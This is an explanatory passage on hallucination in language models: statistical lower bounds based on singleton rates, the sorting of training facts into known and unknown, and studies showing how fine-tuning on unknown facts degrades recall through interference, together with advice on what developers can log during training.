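The theorem needs a value for $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, which can be estimated for some facts by counting. Kalai and Vempala (2024) showed how in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which preceded the general theorem. Their estimate covers what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts, such as that a named person had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. By contrast, a model can learn the rule behind a comparison such as 572 < 120,523, and they found no statistical reason for a model to get such facts wrong.

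The estimate uses a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 birthday notices, 200 are about people who appear only once. The chance that the next notice is about someone new is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A large number of single appearances suggests that the collection has missed many more facts.

Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on $N$ examples of arbitrary facts satisfies

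$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The key step in the proof is that training can't depend on the answers to questions that were missing from the data. One can therefore imagine drawing those answers at random after training has finished. No classifier can then do better than chance on them, so its expected error rate on them is one half, and doubling that recovers the whole share of missing facts.

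With 100 million birthday examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the minimum is about 18% before subtracting $\delta$. The earlier bound of Kalai and Vempala is much weaker for birthdays because, in its simplest form, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. That is 82 percentage points when each true date has 364 false alternatives. The bound suits facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what and where.

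The errors these results predict can all be about facts the model never saw, rather than facts it saw once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorizes every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses evenly about the rest. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the minimum could not be much higher for models with $\delta = 0$.

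The estimate fits the case of country capitals, which appear many times in any large collection of text. Their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Academic references should also have a low singleton rate because authors and publishers list them in many places, yet models have often invented references. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but it means that a shortage of facts in the data can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database.

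### How far the argument applies to fine-tuning

The general inequality holds for any model and any error-free training distribution, so it isn't limited to pre-training. The version for questions and answers covers data that looks more like a fine-tuning dataset than ordinary web text. It assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, and a fine-tuned model will probably make more errors if they don't. However, $\delta$ may not be small after fine-tuning, because a short run, or one that changes only a few parameters, may stop well before the model matches the new distribution.

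The bound based on single appearances has a bigger problem, because a fine-tuned model has already learned facts in pre-training. Suppose a developer writes 2,000 questions and answers without repeating a fact, so the singleton rate is 100%. If the base model already knows the answers to 80% of such questions, it only has to guess on the other 20%. The proof fails because it assumes that the missing answers are drawn after training, when many of them are already in the model's weights. The share of facts that the base model doesn't know is therefore a better guide than the number of times each fact appears in the fine-tuning data.

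The bound is also nearly useless at the size of many fine-tuning datasets, even when all the facts are new. With fewer than about 8,000 examples, the term $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ is greater than 1, so the bound is below zero whatever the singleton rate. For the 2,274 conversations in Hosen's dataset, the term is 1.7. The term is this large because the proof is conservative. A model fine-tuned on a small dataset can still make many errors, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

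Abstaining is the main way to avoid the bound. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, giving the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise outputs "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) proves that, in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that gives probability to anything beyond the facts in its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate at a comparable rate, however large that data is.

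Adding abstentions to the training data doesn't necessarily stop a model from guessing. In the theorem's setting, the training text answers each question with some fixed probability, regardless of what the model has learned. A calibrated model copies that probability, so if the text answers 70% of the time, the model will guess on 70% of the questions whose answers it never saw. Kang and colleagues' random abstentions had much the same effect, because they were unrelated to what the model had learned. Their targeted version made "I don't know" the reference answer to every unfamiliar question. Abstaining then gave the lowest loss on those questions, so calibration and accuracy no longer conflicted. Later training can undo this if developers choose models by tests that score an abstention as a failure.

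### Repeating facts in fine-tuning data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the effect of single appearances directly. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the error rate could stay well below the share of single appearances without violating the bound.

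For fine-tuning, they wrote 10,000 biographies of invented people, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Since the people did not exist, the models could not have learned these facts in pre-training. They then drew training sets of 10,000 biographies with varying amounts of repetition, so that the share seen only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. They fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, older model families from Google and OpenAI.

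Researchers measured two kinds of error. To test prompted recall, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "birthday is", and checked whether its most probable completion was correct. To measure open-ended errors, they had the model write biographies and counted the false statements. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that writes only about a few people it has memorized will produce accurate biographies but fail most prompts about everyone else.

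Models trained on sets with fewer facts that appeared only once learned faster and did better on both measures. This agrees with the theory but doesn't show that its mechanism caused the improvement. With the number of training examples fixed, more repetition also means fewer people to learn about and more chances to memorize each one. The improvement could come from easier memorization as much as from fewer missing facts. Miao and Kearns present the relationship as qualitative because its strength varied with the model and the data.

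They also tried making a model miscalibrated by repeating part of its training data, which they call upweighting. In one run with T5-small, 27.65% of the facts appeared once. They trained normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times. Open-ended errors fell by about 40%, while prompted recall stayed roughly where it was before the change. Without the change, prompted recall kept improving slowly, but open-ended errors remained higher.

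Miao and Kearns think the repeated examples shifted probability toward facts the model was already confident about, so it wrote about uncertain ones less often. The model had not learned more facts. They warn that the model might also bring up the repeated facts too often. For a developer building a question-answering assistant, prompted recall is closer to actual use because the user decides whom to ask about, and the gain disappears on that measure.

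The results also depended on the type of model. The late repetition helped both T5 models, which use separate networks to read the input and write the output. But it increased open-ended errors in both GPT-2 models, which use a single network for both, as most current chat models do. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced the GPT-2 models' errors by 8–10%. Repeating them at both the start and the end had little or no effect on any of the four models.

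## Sorting the training examples and watching the run

A developer can find out which facts in a dataset are new to a model by asking the base model about each one before training. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) turned this into a procedure called SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) and used it to measure how unknown facts affect a model as fine-tuning proceeds.

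### Asking the base model 170 times

The procedure works on questions with short answers. A base model has not been trained to answer questions, so each prompt starts with a few example questions and their answers.

1. Choose ten random sets of four solved questions of the same type as the test question. For a question about someone's birthplace, these are questions about other people's birthplaces.
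2. Put the test question after each set and record the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when the program always picks the most probable next token. This yields ten answers.
3. Sample 16 more answers from each of the ten prompts at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that sometimes lets through less probable tokens. This yields 160 answers.
4. Compare all 170 answers with the reference answer, and count only exact matches as correct.
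5. Assign the question to one of four categories.

The examples below are real questions from the study. The first three categories count as known.

| Category | Rule | Question and correct answer | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes, every time |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
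| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: actor, film director. Sampled: journalist, musician |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

Of about 82,000 training questions, 24% were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. The mix depended heavily on the type of question. Of the questions asking which country a place is in, 56% were HighlyKnown and only 5% were Unknown. For questions about birthplaces, the figures were 5% and 53%.

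Sorting a dataset of 2,000 questions this way requires 340,000 short answers, which is practical for a small model. Longer training answers need an extra step, so Becker and colleagues split them into single claims.

### Where the sorting goes wrong

Exact matching rejects some correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed the match and found that 90 were wrong. Six were paraphrases of the correct answer, and four were more or less specific than the reference. For example, placing Benedict in Minnesota instead of Hubbard County, Minnesota, would have counted as wrong.

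A model can also store a fact that it never produces. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a simple classifier to judge candidate answers from the model's internal state. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts. SLiCK would probably label such facts Unknown.

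Lucky guesses can cause the opposite mistake, where a fact the model doesn't know is labeled WeaklyKnown. Suppose a model has learned nothing about Scott McGrew, but each sampled answer has a 2% chance of being "journalist" because the job is common. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of 160 is correct is $1 - 0.98^{160}$, or 96%, so the fact will very likely be labeled this way. *Inside-Out* avoided this problem by asking only about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. The WeaklyKnown label is less reliable for datasets with many questions about occupations or countries.

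The Unknown label was fairly accurate in one check. After fine-tuning on other facts, no version of the model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Using ten different prompts made the label more accurate, since with fewer prompts, more of the questions labeled Unknown turned out to be answerable after fine-tuning.

### Varying the share of unknown facts

For their main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They took their data from EntityQuestions, a set of questions such as "Where is Paris located?" built from entries in the public database Wikidata. They kept 12 types of question for training and removed any overlap in people, places and answers between the training and test sets, so no fact in the training data could help with a test question and the model had to rely on what it had learned in pre-training.

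Every training set had 6,142 examples, and only the share of Unknown ones varied. Each run lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and by the end the model answered every training question correctly. After each epoch, the researchers measured accuracy on a separate development set. Accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, and they called the peak epoch the early stop.

A larger share of unknown facts lowered test accuracy however long the training lasted, but lowered it much more after 50 epochs than at the early stop. The drop could have come from the unknown facts themselves or from having fewer useful examples, so models were also trained with the unknown examples removed. At the early stop, removing them made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models trained without them were clearly more accurate, and had lost very little accuracy since their own early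 stop.

The model learned the known examples faster than the unknown ones. When training stopped early, it answered most of the known examples correctly but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The unknown examples were nearly harmless at that point because the model had barely learned them.

A regression on results from every epoch and every training set puts numbers on this:

$$\text{Test accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

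Here $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has fitted, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy. For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, it gives these predictions:

| Examples the model has fitted | Training accuracy | Predicted test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
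| The known half | 50% | 40.6% |
| The known half and half of the unknown ones | 75% | 38.5% |
| All of them | 100% | 36.4% |

The real model scored 43.0% on such a dataset at the early stop and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The equation underestimates both scores by more than two points, but it predicts the drop between them almost exactly.

The table also shows why a model can reach perfect training accuracy and its worst test result at the same time. The base model already gives a fair amount of probability to the correct answers in the known examples, so it fits those first. Any later progress on the training set must come from memorizing the unknown examples. A developer who watches only the training set will see as much progress in the second half of the run as in the first.

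The regression alone can't show that fitting unknown examples causes the harm, because a model that trains for longer also fits more of them. The runs without unknown facts are better evidence, since 50 epochs of training on known facts did little harm.

Accuracy also fell on seven types of question that were not in the training data. For example, training on unknown locations could lower accuracy on questions about who founded a company. The coefficients were smaller for these questions, at +3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones. The largest drop was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the trained question types.

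### Why the best-known facts are not the best examples

Gekhman and colleagues next trained the model on one category at a time, again with 6,142 examples. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy in percent, first at the early stop and then after 50 epochs. "Natural mix" means the categories in their original proportions.

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
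|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

The fall from 95.6% to 55.8% is the clearest sign of harm in the study. The test set has 2,464 HighlyKnown questions, so the fall amounts to about 980 questions that the base model had answered correctly with all ten prompts.

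The MaybeKnown examples made the best training set, though one might expect the HighlyKnown examples to. At the early stop, training on MaybeKnown examples gave an overall accuracy 3.1 points higher than training on HighlyKnown examples. About 2.5 of those points came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell only negligibly.

A plausible explanation is that the model learns little from a HighlyKnown example beyond the answer format, because it already ranks the correct answer first. On the question about Toledo District, the model sometimes gives the correct answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes gives Belmopan, the capital of Belize. Lowering the loss on such an example trains the model to favor the correct answer over a more familiar one, and it could then do the same for other facts it only partly knows. The experiment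 shows the benefit but doesn't test this explanation.

When training stopped early, the natural mix did almost as well as the MaybeKnown set, so a dataset only needs to include some MaybeKnown examples. After 50 epochs the natural mix had fallen behind, probably because it also contained WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts.

### The same pattern in open models

These results come from one model that outsiders can't inspect, and few developers train for 50 epochs. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the basic experiment on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They sorted the facts using 20 prompts, each containing three solved questions, and kept only the two extreme categories, HighlyKnown and Unknown. The training set had 8,000 facts from each category, covering four types of fact, such as the country a place is in and the language of a written work. They kept a separate group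 of HighlyKnown facts out of training.

Accuracy on these held-out known facts peaked at 93% within the first one or two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and leveled off once the model had learned nearly all of them. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%, so fine-tuning by itself did not cause the drop.

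Two larger models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, ended at 85–86%, 11–12 points below the same models trained on known facts alone. Bigger models seem to lose somewhat less, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Accuracy fell more on less securely known facts. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, it dropped from about 64% to 43% in the smallest model and by 18–19 points in the larger two. Training only on HighlyKnown facts also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, from roughly 16% to below 5%.

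The number of epochs is also a poor guide to when the damage starts, so a developer can't carry a rule such as "stop after three epochs" from one project to another. PaLM 2-S reached its best accuracy after 5 to 10 epochs and Qwen after one or two. But one epoch was 48 parameter updates in the first study and 1,000 in the second, and the second used a learning rate five times as high.

### Losing old facts before gaining new ones

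In both studies, accuracy on old facts fell while the model was learning new ones. *How do language models learn facts?* reports a different order of events in a 44-million-parameter model trained from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people.

The researchers compared the model's loss on facts such as a person's university with a no-knowledge baseline, the loss of the blind guess described earlier. If the loss is above this baseline for people the model has never read about, the model is guessing with too much confidence.

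Early in training, the model's loss on people outside the training data matched the baseline. It rose above the baseline at about the time the model began to learn facts about people in the training data, which means the model became overconfident about unfamiliar people before any fine-tuning. It was still less confident about them than about people in the training data, so its probabilities still gave some indication of which answers were guesses.

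The researchers then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people only. Its performance on the original 64,000 collapsed within a few hundred updates, when it had learned very little about the new people, whom it learned about later and more slowly. Mixing some of the old biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced how much the model had forgotten by the end but didn't prevent the initial drop.

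Further training on people the model had already read about caused no such collapse. In one test, a model knew roughly half the facts about people who rarely appeared in its training data, and fine-tuning on those people raised the figure to nearly 70%.

PaLM 2-S, by contrast, still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly at its early stop, even when it trained only on unknown facts. The small model had no new question format to learn, so nothing offset its early losses, and its knowledge may have been more fragile. If a model can lose old facts before it learns new ones, a developer who waits until it has learned the unknown training examples may notice the damage too late.

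### Unknown facts concentrated in one type

Looking only at the overall share of unknown facts can also miss a problem. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people with four facts each: birth year, death year, major and university. Through further pre-training, they taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of these people, then used half of the 2,000 for fine-tuning and half for testing. The other 1,000 people remained unknown to the model.

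Researchers fine-tuned the model on known facts of all four types, then replaced the facts of one type at a time with unknown ones. Test accuracy on the replaced type fell by more than half. For universities, it fell from 44.2% to 17.9%, while accuracy on the other three types fell by only 1.1 to 2.1 points.

The researchers also varied how many known facts of one type they replaced with unknown ones. Accuracy declined gradually at first when the remaining known facts of that type stayed in the training set, but even a few unknown facts caused a severe drop when those known facts were removed. Removing examples also made the training set smaller, so some of that drop may come from less practice with the question type. The main pattern also appeared with real facts from Wikidata.

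Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples contain facts the model doesn't know, and those 50 are the only examples about drug doses. Just 5% of all the examples are unknown, but every drug dose in the dataset is new to the model. A developer should therefore count known and unknown examples separately for each type of fact.

### What to log besides the loss

The most informative addition is accuracy on held-out known facts. Before training, the developer sorts some facts of the same types as those in the dataset, sets aside a few hundred that the base model knows, and asks about them at regular intervals during the run. Accuracy on the training facts, split into known and unknown, helps to explain any change. A made-up log might look like this:

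| Epoch | Validation loss | Known training facts | Unknown training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 88% | 2% | 92% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 97% | 9% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 99% | 35% | 87% |
| 4 | 0.77 | 99% | 70% | 81% |

Validation loss is best at epoch 4, but accuracy on the held-out facts is best at epoch 2. With 500 held-out questions, the fall in accuracy from 93% to 87% is 30 questions, which is unlikely to be noise. With 50 questions, it would be only three, which could be.

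Scores for general answer quality don't replace this check. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a real instruction dataset, the fall in accuracy described earlier began after the third epoch. An AI judge still rated the model's answers best at the fourth epoch, when accuracy on known facts had dropped from 86.9% to 80.3%. The final version was only 2.6 points below the base model, so comparing just those two would have missed most of the drop.

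The log should have a separate line for accuracy on MaybeKnown facts, because it fell further than accuracy on HighlyKnown facts in all three models that Kaplan and colleagues tested. Each type of fact should also have its own line, since the average can hide a collapse in one type. The first few checks should come about every hundred updates. If an epoch has 1,000 updates, checking only at the end of each epoch could miss an early collapse like the one in the small model trained on biographies.

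The developer can measure guessing with questions about people or things the model has never encountered. For these questions, the developer can log the loss on the fact tokens alongside the no-knowledge baseline, and the average probability of the model's top answer. If that probability rises during training, the model is becoming more confident in answers it has no basis for, even if its accuracy on the known facts hasn't changed yet.

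## Finding the cause: overwritten facts or a learned habit of answering

A log like the one above can show that a fine-tuned model makes more false claims, but not why. Fine-tuning may have overwritten facts the model had already learned, or it may have trained the model to answer questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Schulman (2023), in the recorded talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argued that supervised fine-tuning is not enough to avoid hallucination. Researchers also call this training behavior cloning, because the model learns to copy what someone else wrote. The writer of a reference answer usually knew the fact, but the model may not. After training on thousands of answers with facts it doesn't know, the model may learn to give every question a specific answer. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language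 Models*, made a similar argument for training with rewards instead of reference answers.

A second explanation is that the model has a fixed number of parameters, so new facts might displace old ones once its storage is nearly full. The third, interference, is that the model stores facts about similar things in overlapping ways, so changing its answer for one name also changes its answers for similar names.

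Kaplan and colleagues worked out what each explanation predicts about facts the model knew before fine-tuning:

| Explanation | Which known facts suffer | What makes the damage worse |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of answering | All kinds, whatever the new names look like | More training on answers the model doesn't know |
| Full capacity | All kinds | More new facts |
| Interference | Mainly facts about similar things | More new facts, but only if they resemble old ones |

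More than one explanation can be true at once, but the predictions differ enough to test.

### A million invented places

Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on made-up answers to one question, "Which country is X located in?" They made one set of names by recombining pieces of real place names, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and another from random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They paired each name with a random real country and varied the number of new facts from 1,000 to 1 million.

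The model learned all the new facts in every run and kept at least 90% accuracy on the known facts in its training data. On held-out known facts, accuracy fell 39 points from its peak with a million city-like names, but 0 to 4 points with random identifiers, however many there were.

If the model had too little capacity, both cases should have caused damage, since a million identifiers need at least as much storage as a million city-like names. A shortage is also unlikely because the countries need little storage. Picking one of about 200 countries takes $\log_2 200 = 7.6$ bits, so the countries for a million places take 7.6 million bits, or about 0.005 bits for each of the model's 1.5 billion parameters.

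The habit explanation also doesn't easily account for this result, because training on either set of names gave the model equal practice at answering questions about places it had never encountered. A defender could reply that, because every identifier begins with "Loc_", the model could have learned to guess after that prefix without changing how it responds to ordinary names.

Kaplan and colleagues ran a graded version of the experiment that answers part of this objection. They replaced one or two tokens of each city-like name with tokens of the kind found in the identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's internal representation of each name and its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

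| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The damage rises gradually, as interference predicts. A rule tied to one prefix would more naturally produce a jump between the identifiers and everything else. The evidence covers only four kinds of name, one type of question and one small model.

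Changing the answers made little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels, a million city-like places still caused a drop of 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers still caused a drop of about 4.

They also measured how far the internal representations of the held-out places moved during training on 10,000 facts. In the first epoch, while the model was learning the question format, the representations shifted by about 5% with either kind of name. The shift then grew to about 11% with city-like names but stayed near 5% with identifiers.

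### How Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's knowledge as an associative memory, a store that pairs each name with an answer. Each name $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The whole memory is one matrix, the sum of one term for each stored name:

$$W = \sum_{z} u_{a(z)}\, k_z^\top$$

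Here $a(z)$ is the answer stored for name $z$. The score of answer $y$ for name $x$ is the dot product of $u_y$ with $W k_x$, where $k_x$ is the key for $x$. The model outputs the answer with the highest score, so it places Milan in Italy as long as Italy's score for Milan is higher than any other country's.

Fine-tuning on a new fact, with name $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, changes the same matrix. To a first approximation, one training step changes the score of answer $y$ for a held-out name $x_h$ by

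$$\delta_y(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The first part of the product is the strength of the push toward $y$. The second is the overlap between the two names' keys.

Suppose a training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 0.5. If keys have length 1 and the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, the same step raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.35. If the step used an identifier whose overlap with Milan is 0.05 instead of Bergadena, it would raise Greece's score for Milan by only 0.025.

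One such push does no harm if Italy leads by 3. But a large dataset contains many pushes in different directions. They partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of their number. If each new fact typically shifts Italy's lead by 0.01, then 10,000 facts shift it by about 1, and a million shift it by about 10, which is enough to make the model forget where Milan is. If each identifier has a tenth of that effect, a million of them shift the lead by about 1, and Italy stays ahead. Kaplan and colleagues express this as an approximate probability of forgetting:

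$$P_{\text{forget}} \approx g(m_h/\sigma_h), \qquad \sigma_h = \eta\sqrt{S_h/d}$$

Here $m_h$ is the correct answer's lead before fine-tuning, $\sigma_h$ is the typical size of the total shift, up to a constant, and $g$ is a decreasing function. The shift depends on $d$, the number of dimensions in a key, and on $S_h$, the sum of the squared overlaps between the held-out name's key and each new name's key. A smaller lead makes forgetting more likely, which would explain why MaybeKnown facts were forgotten more than HighlyKnown ones.

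The formula is meant to predict which facts are forgotten more, not by how much, and it fails when used with the measured similarities to compare datasets of different sizes. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an $S_h$ of at least $0.45^2 \times 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 200,000. For 10,000 city-like names, $S_h$ can't exceed 10,000 even if every name overlaps perfectly with Milan. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. The overlap that matters must be much smaller for identifiers than the cosine suggests. Perhaps all names share a large component unrelated to countries.

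The derivation also keeps the keys fixed, although the experiment found that the representations of held-out places moved. And it assumes that no two new facts have the same answer, which can't be true when a million places are in about two hundred countries. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for interference than the equation.

### How the damage spreads

Dang and colleagues used their invented biographies to study what kind of similarity spreads the damage. They wrote 12 reasoning tasks, such as naming the academic field of a person's major, and four variants of each. The variants differed in whether their wording and meaning resembled the original. They trained models on the original task with unknown people and measured how much accuracy fell compared with training on known people.

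| Test task compared with the trained task | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 100% | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9 |

Wording mattered far more than meaning. Kaplan and colleagues call the overlap in their experiment semantic, but their city-like names share pieces of spelling with real names, so that experiment can't separate the effects of wording and meaning either. A developer checking for damage should include questions that are phrased like the training questions but ask about something else.

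To find the cause, Dang and colleagues also examined the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. The more unknown facts the training data contained, the less attention the model gave to the person's name just before it output the answer. The rest of the question is the same for everyone, so a model that doesn't use the name can do little except make the blind guess described earlier. It can then guess even about people whose facts it has already learned.

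Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan had already predicted such a shift in *Understanding finetuning for factual knowledge extraction* (2024). They prove that, in a one-layer model, training on obscure facts helps move attention from the name to the words that specify the type of question, while training on well-known facts counteracts this.

To test whether the loss of attention to names causes errors, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its state before training. With the penalty, accuracy fell much less, both on the type of fact that had been replaced with unknown ones and on real questions from Wikidata. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to names fell even further than without the penalty, so the loss of attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

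*How do language models learn facts?* instead attributes the damage to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge. When its small model learned about new people and forgot the old ones, the attention patterns remained stable, and a toy network with no attention showed the same collapse. Kaplan and colleagues' results also support this, since updating only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as updating the whole model.

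The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Dang and colleagues compared each model with one fine-tuned on known facts, and fine-tuning on known facts itself increases attention to names. Some of the "lost" attention could therefore be an increase in the comparison model rather than a drop in the model being tested.

### Facts that turn up in the wrong answers

A single new text can also affect unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, mixed into ordinary training data. Each text contained one of 12 keywords for colors, places, jobs or foods. After learning a text that associated joy with the color vermilion, a model began to use "vermilion" for the color of sand, polluted water and human skin. It had previously answered those questions with high certainty.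 The effect was much weaker for questions on other themes, such as jobs.

The keyword's probability before training was the best predictor of this leakage. Keywords to which the model gave a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in their original text tended to leak into other answers, and more probable keywords leaked little. The threshold corresponds to a loss of 6.9 nats on the fact token, which a developer can measure before training to find the riskiest examples. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough for the pattern to appear.

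Rewriting the texts to introduce the surprising keyword more gradually reduced leakage by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in two open models, which suggests that surprise is part of the cause. The associative-memory equation fits this result, because its update toward the new answer is larger when the model assigns that answer a low probability. But Sun and colleagues found that leakage rose with memorization of the text in PaLM 2 and not in Llama or Gemma, and they write that the mechanism "still eludes us".

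In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) propose that a model may answer question A with phrases or facts from the training answer to question B. Their general equation, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to the first token of an answer, describes how a training step on question $x$ with answer $y$ changes the predictions for another question $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x')\; \mathcal{K}(x', x)\; \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

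$\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's prediction and the training answer. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a parameter change that affects one question also affects the other, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probability. As in the Bergadena example, the effect depends on both the size of the correction and the similarity between the two questions.

Ren and Sutherland's measurements agree with the proposal. During supervised fine-tuning, the model assigned a steadily higher probability to answering one training question with another's answer. This doesn't establish how many of a fine-tuned model's actual errors are borrowed from other questions, and Ren and Sutherland call the explanation hypothetical.

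### Erased or out of reach

A wrong answer doesn't prove that fine-tuning erased the fact, and a test by Dang and colleagues suggests that many facts survive. They trained a model only on facts it didn't know, then added facts it did know at the end, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy on other known facts rose nearly to that of a model trained entirely on known ones. Mixing the same examples in random order worked less well. The late examples also helped with types of fact they didn't include. Examples about other people and other types of fact couldn't have restored the tested facts if the first stage of training had erased them.

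*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't access. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model "encodes" a fact if it usually produces the fact when given the original passage up to that point. It "knows" the fact only if it usually answers all four questions about it correctly. Two of these ask for the second item in the passage (where did Oasis play their first show?) and two ask for the first (which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club?).

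Leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They still failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts when they answered without reasoning, and 11–12% when they were allowed to reason first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those it didn't encode.

The difference between encoding and recall was clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited. The models also had more trouble recalling a band from its venue than a venue from its band, but on multiple-choice questions they recognized the correct answer about equally well in both directions.

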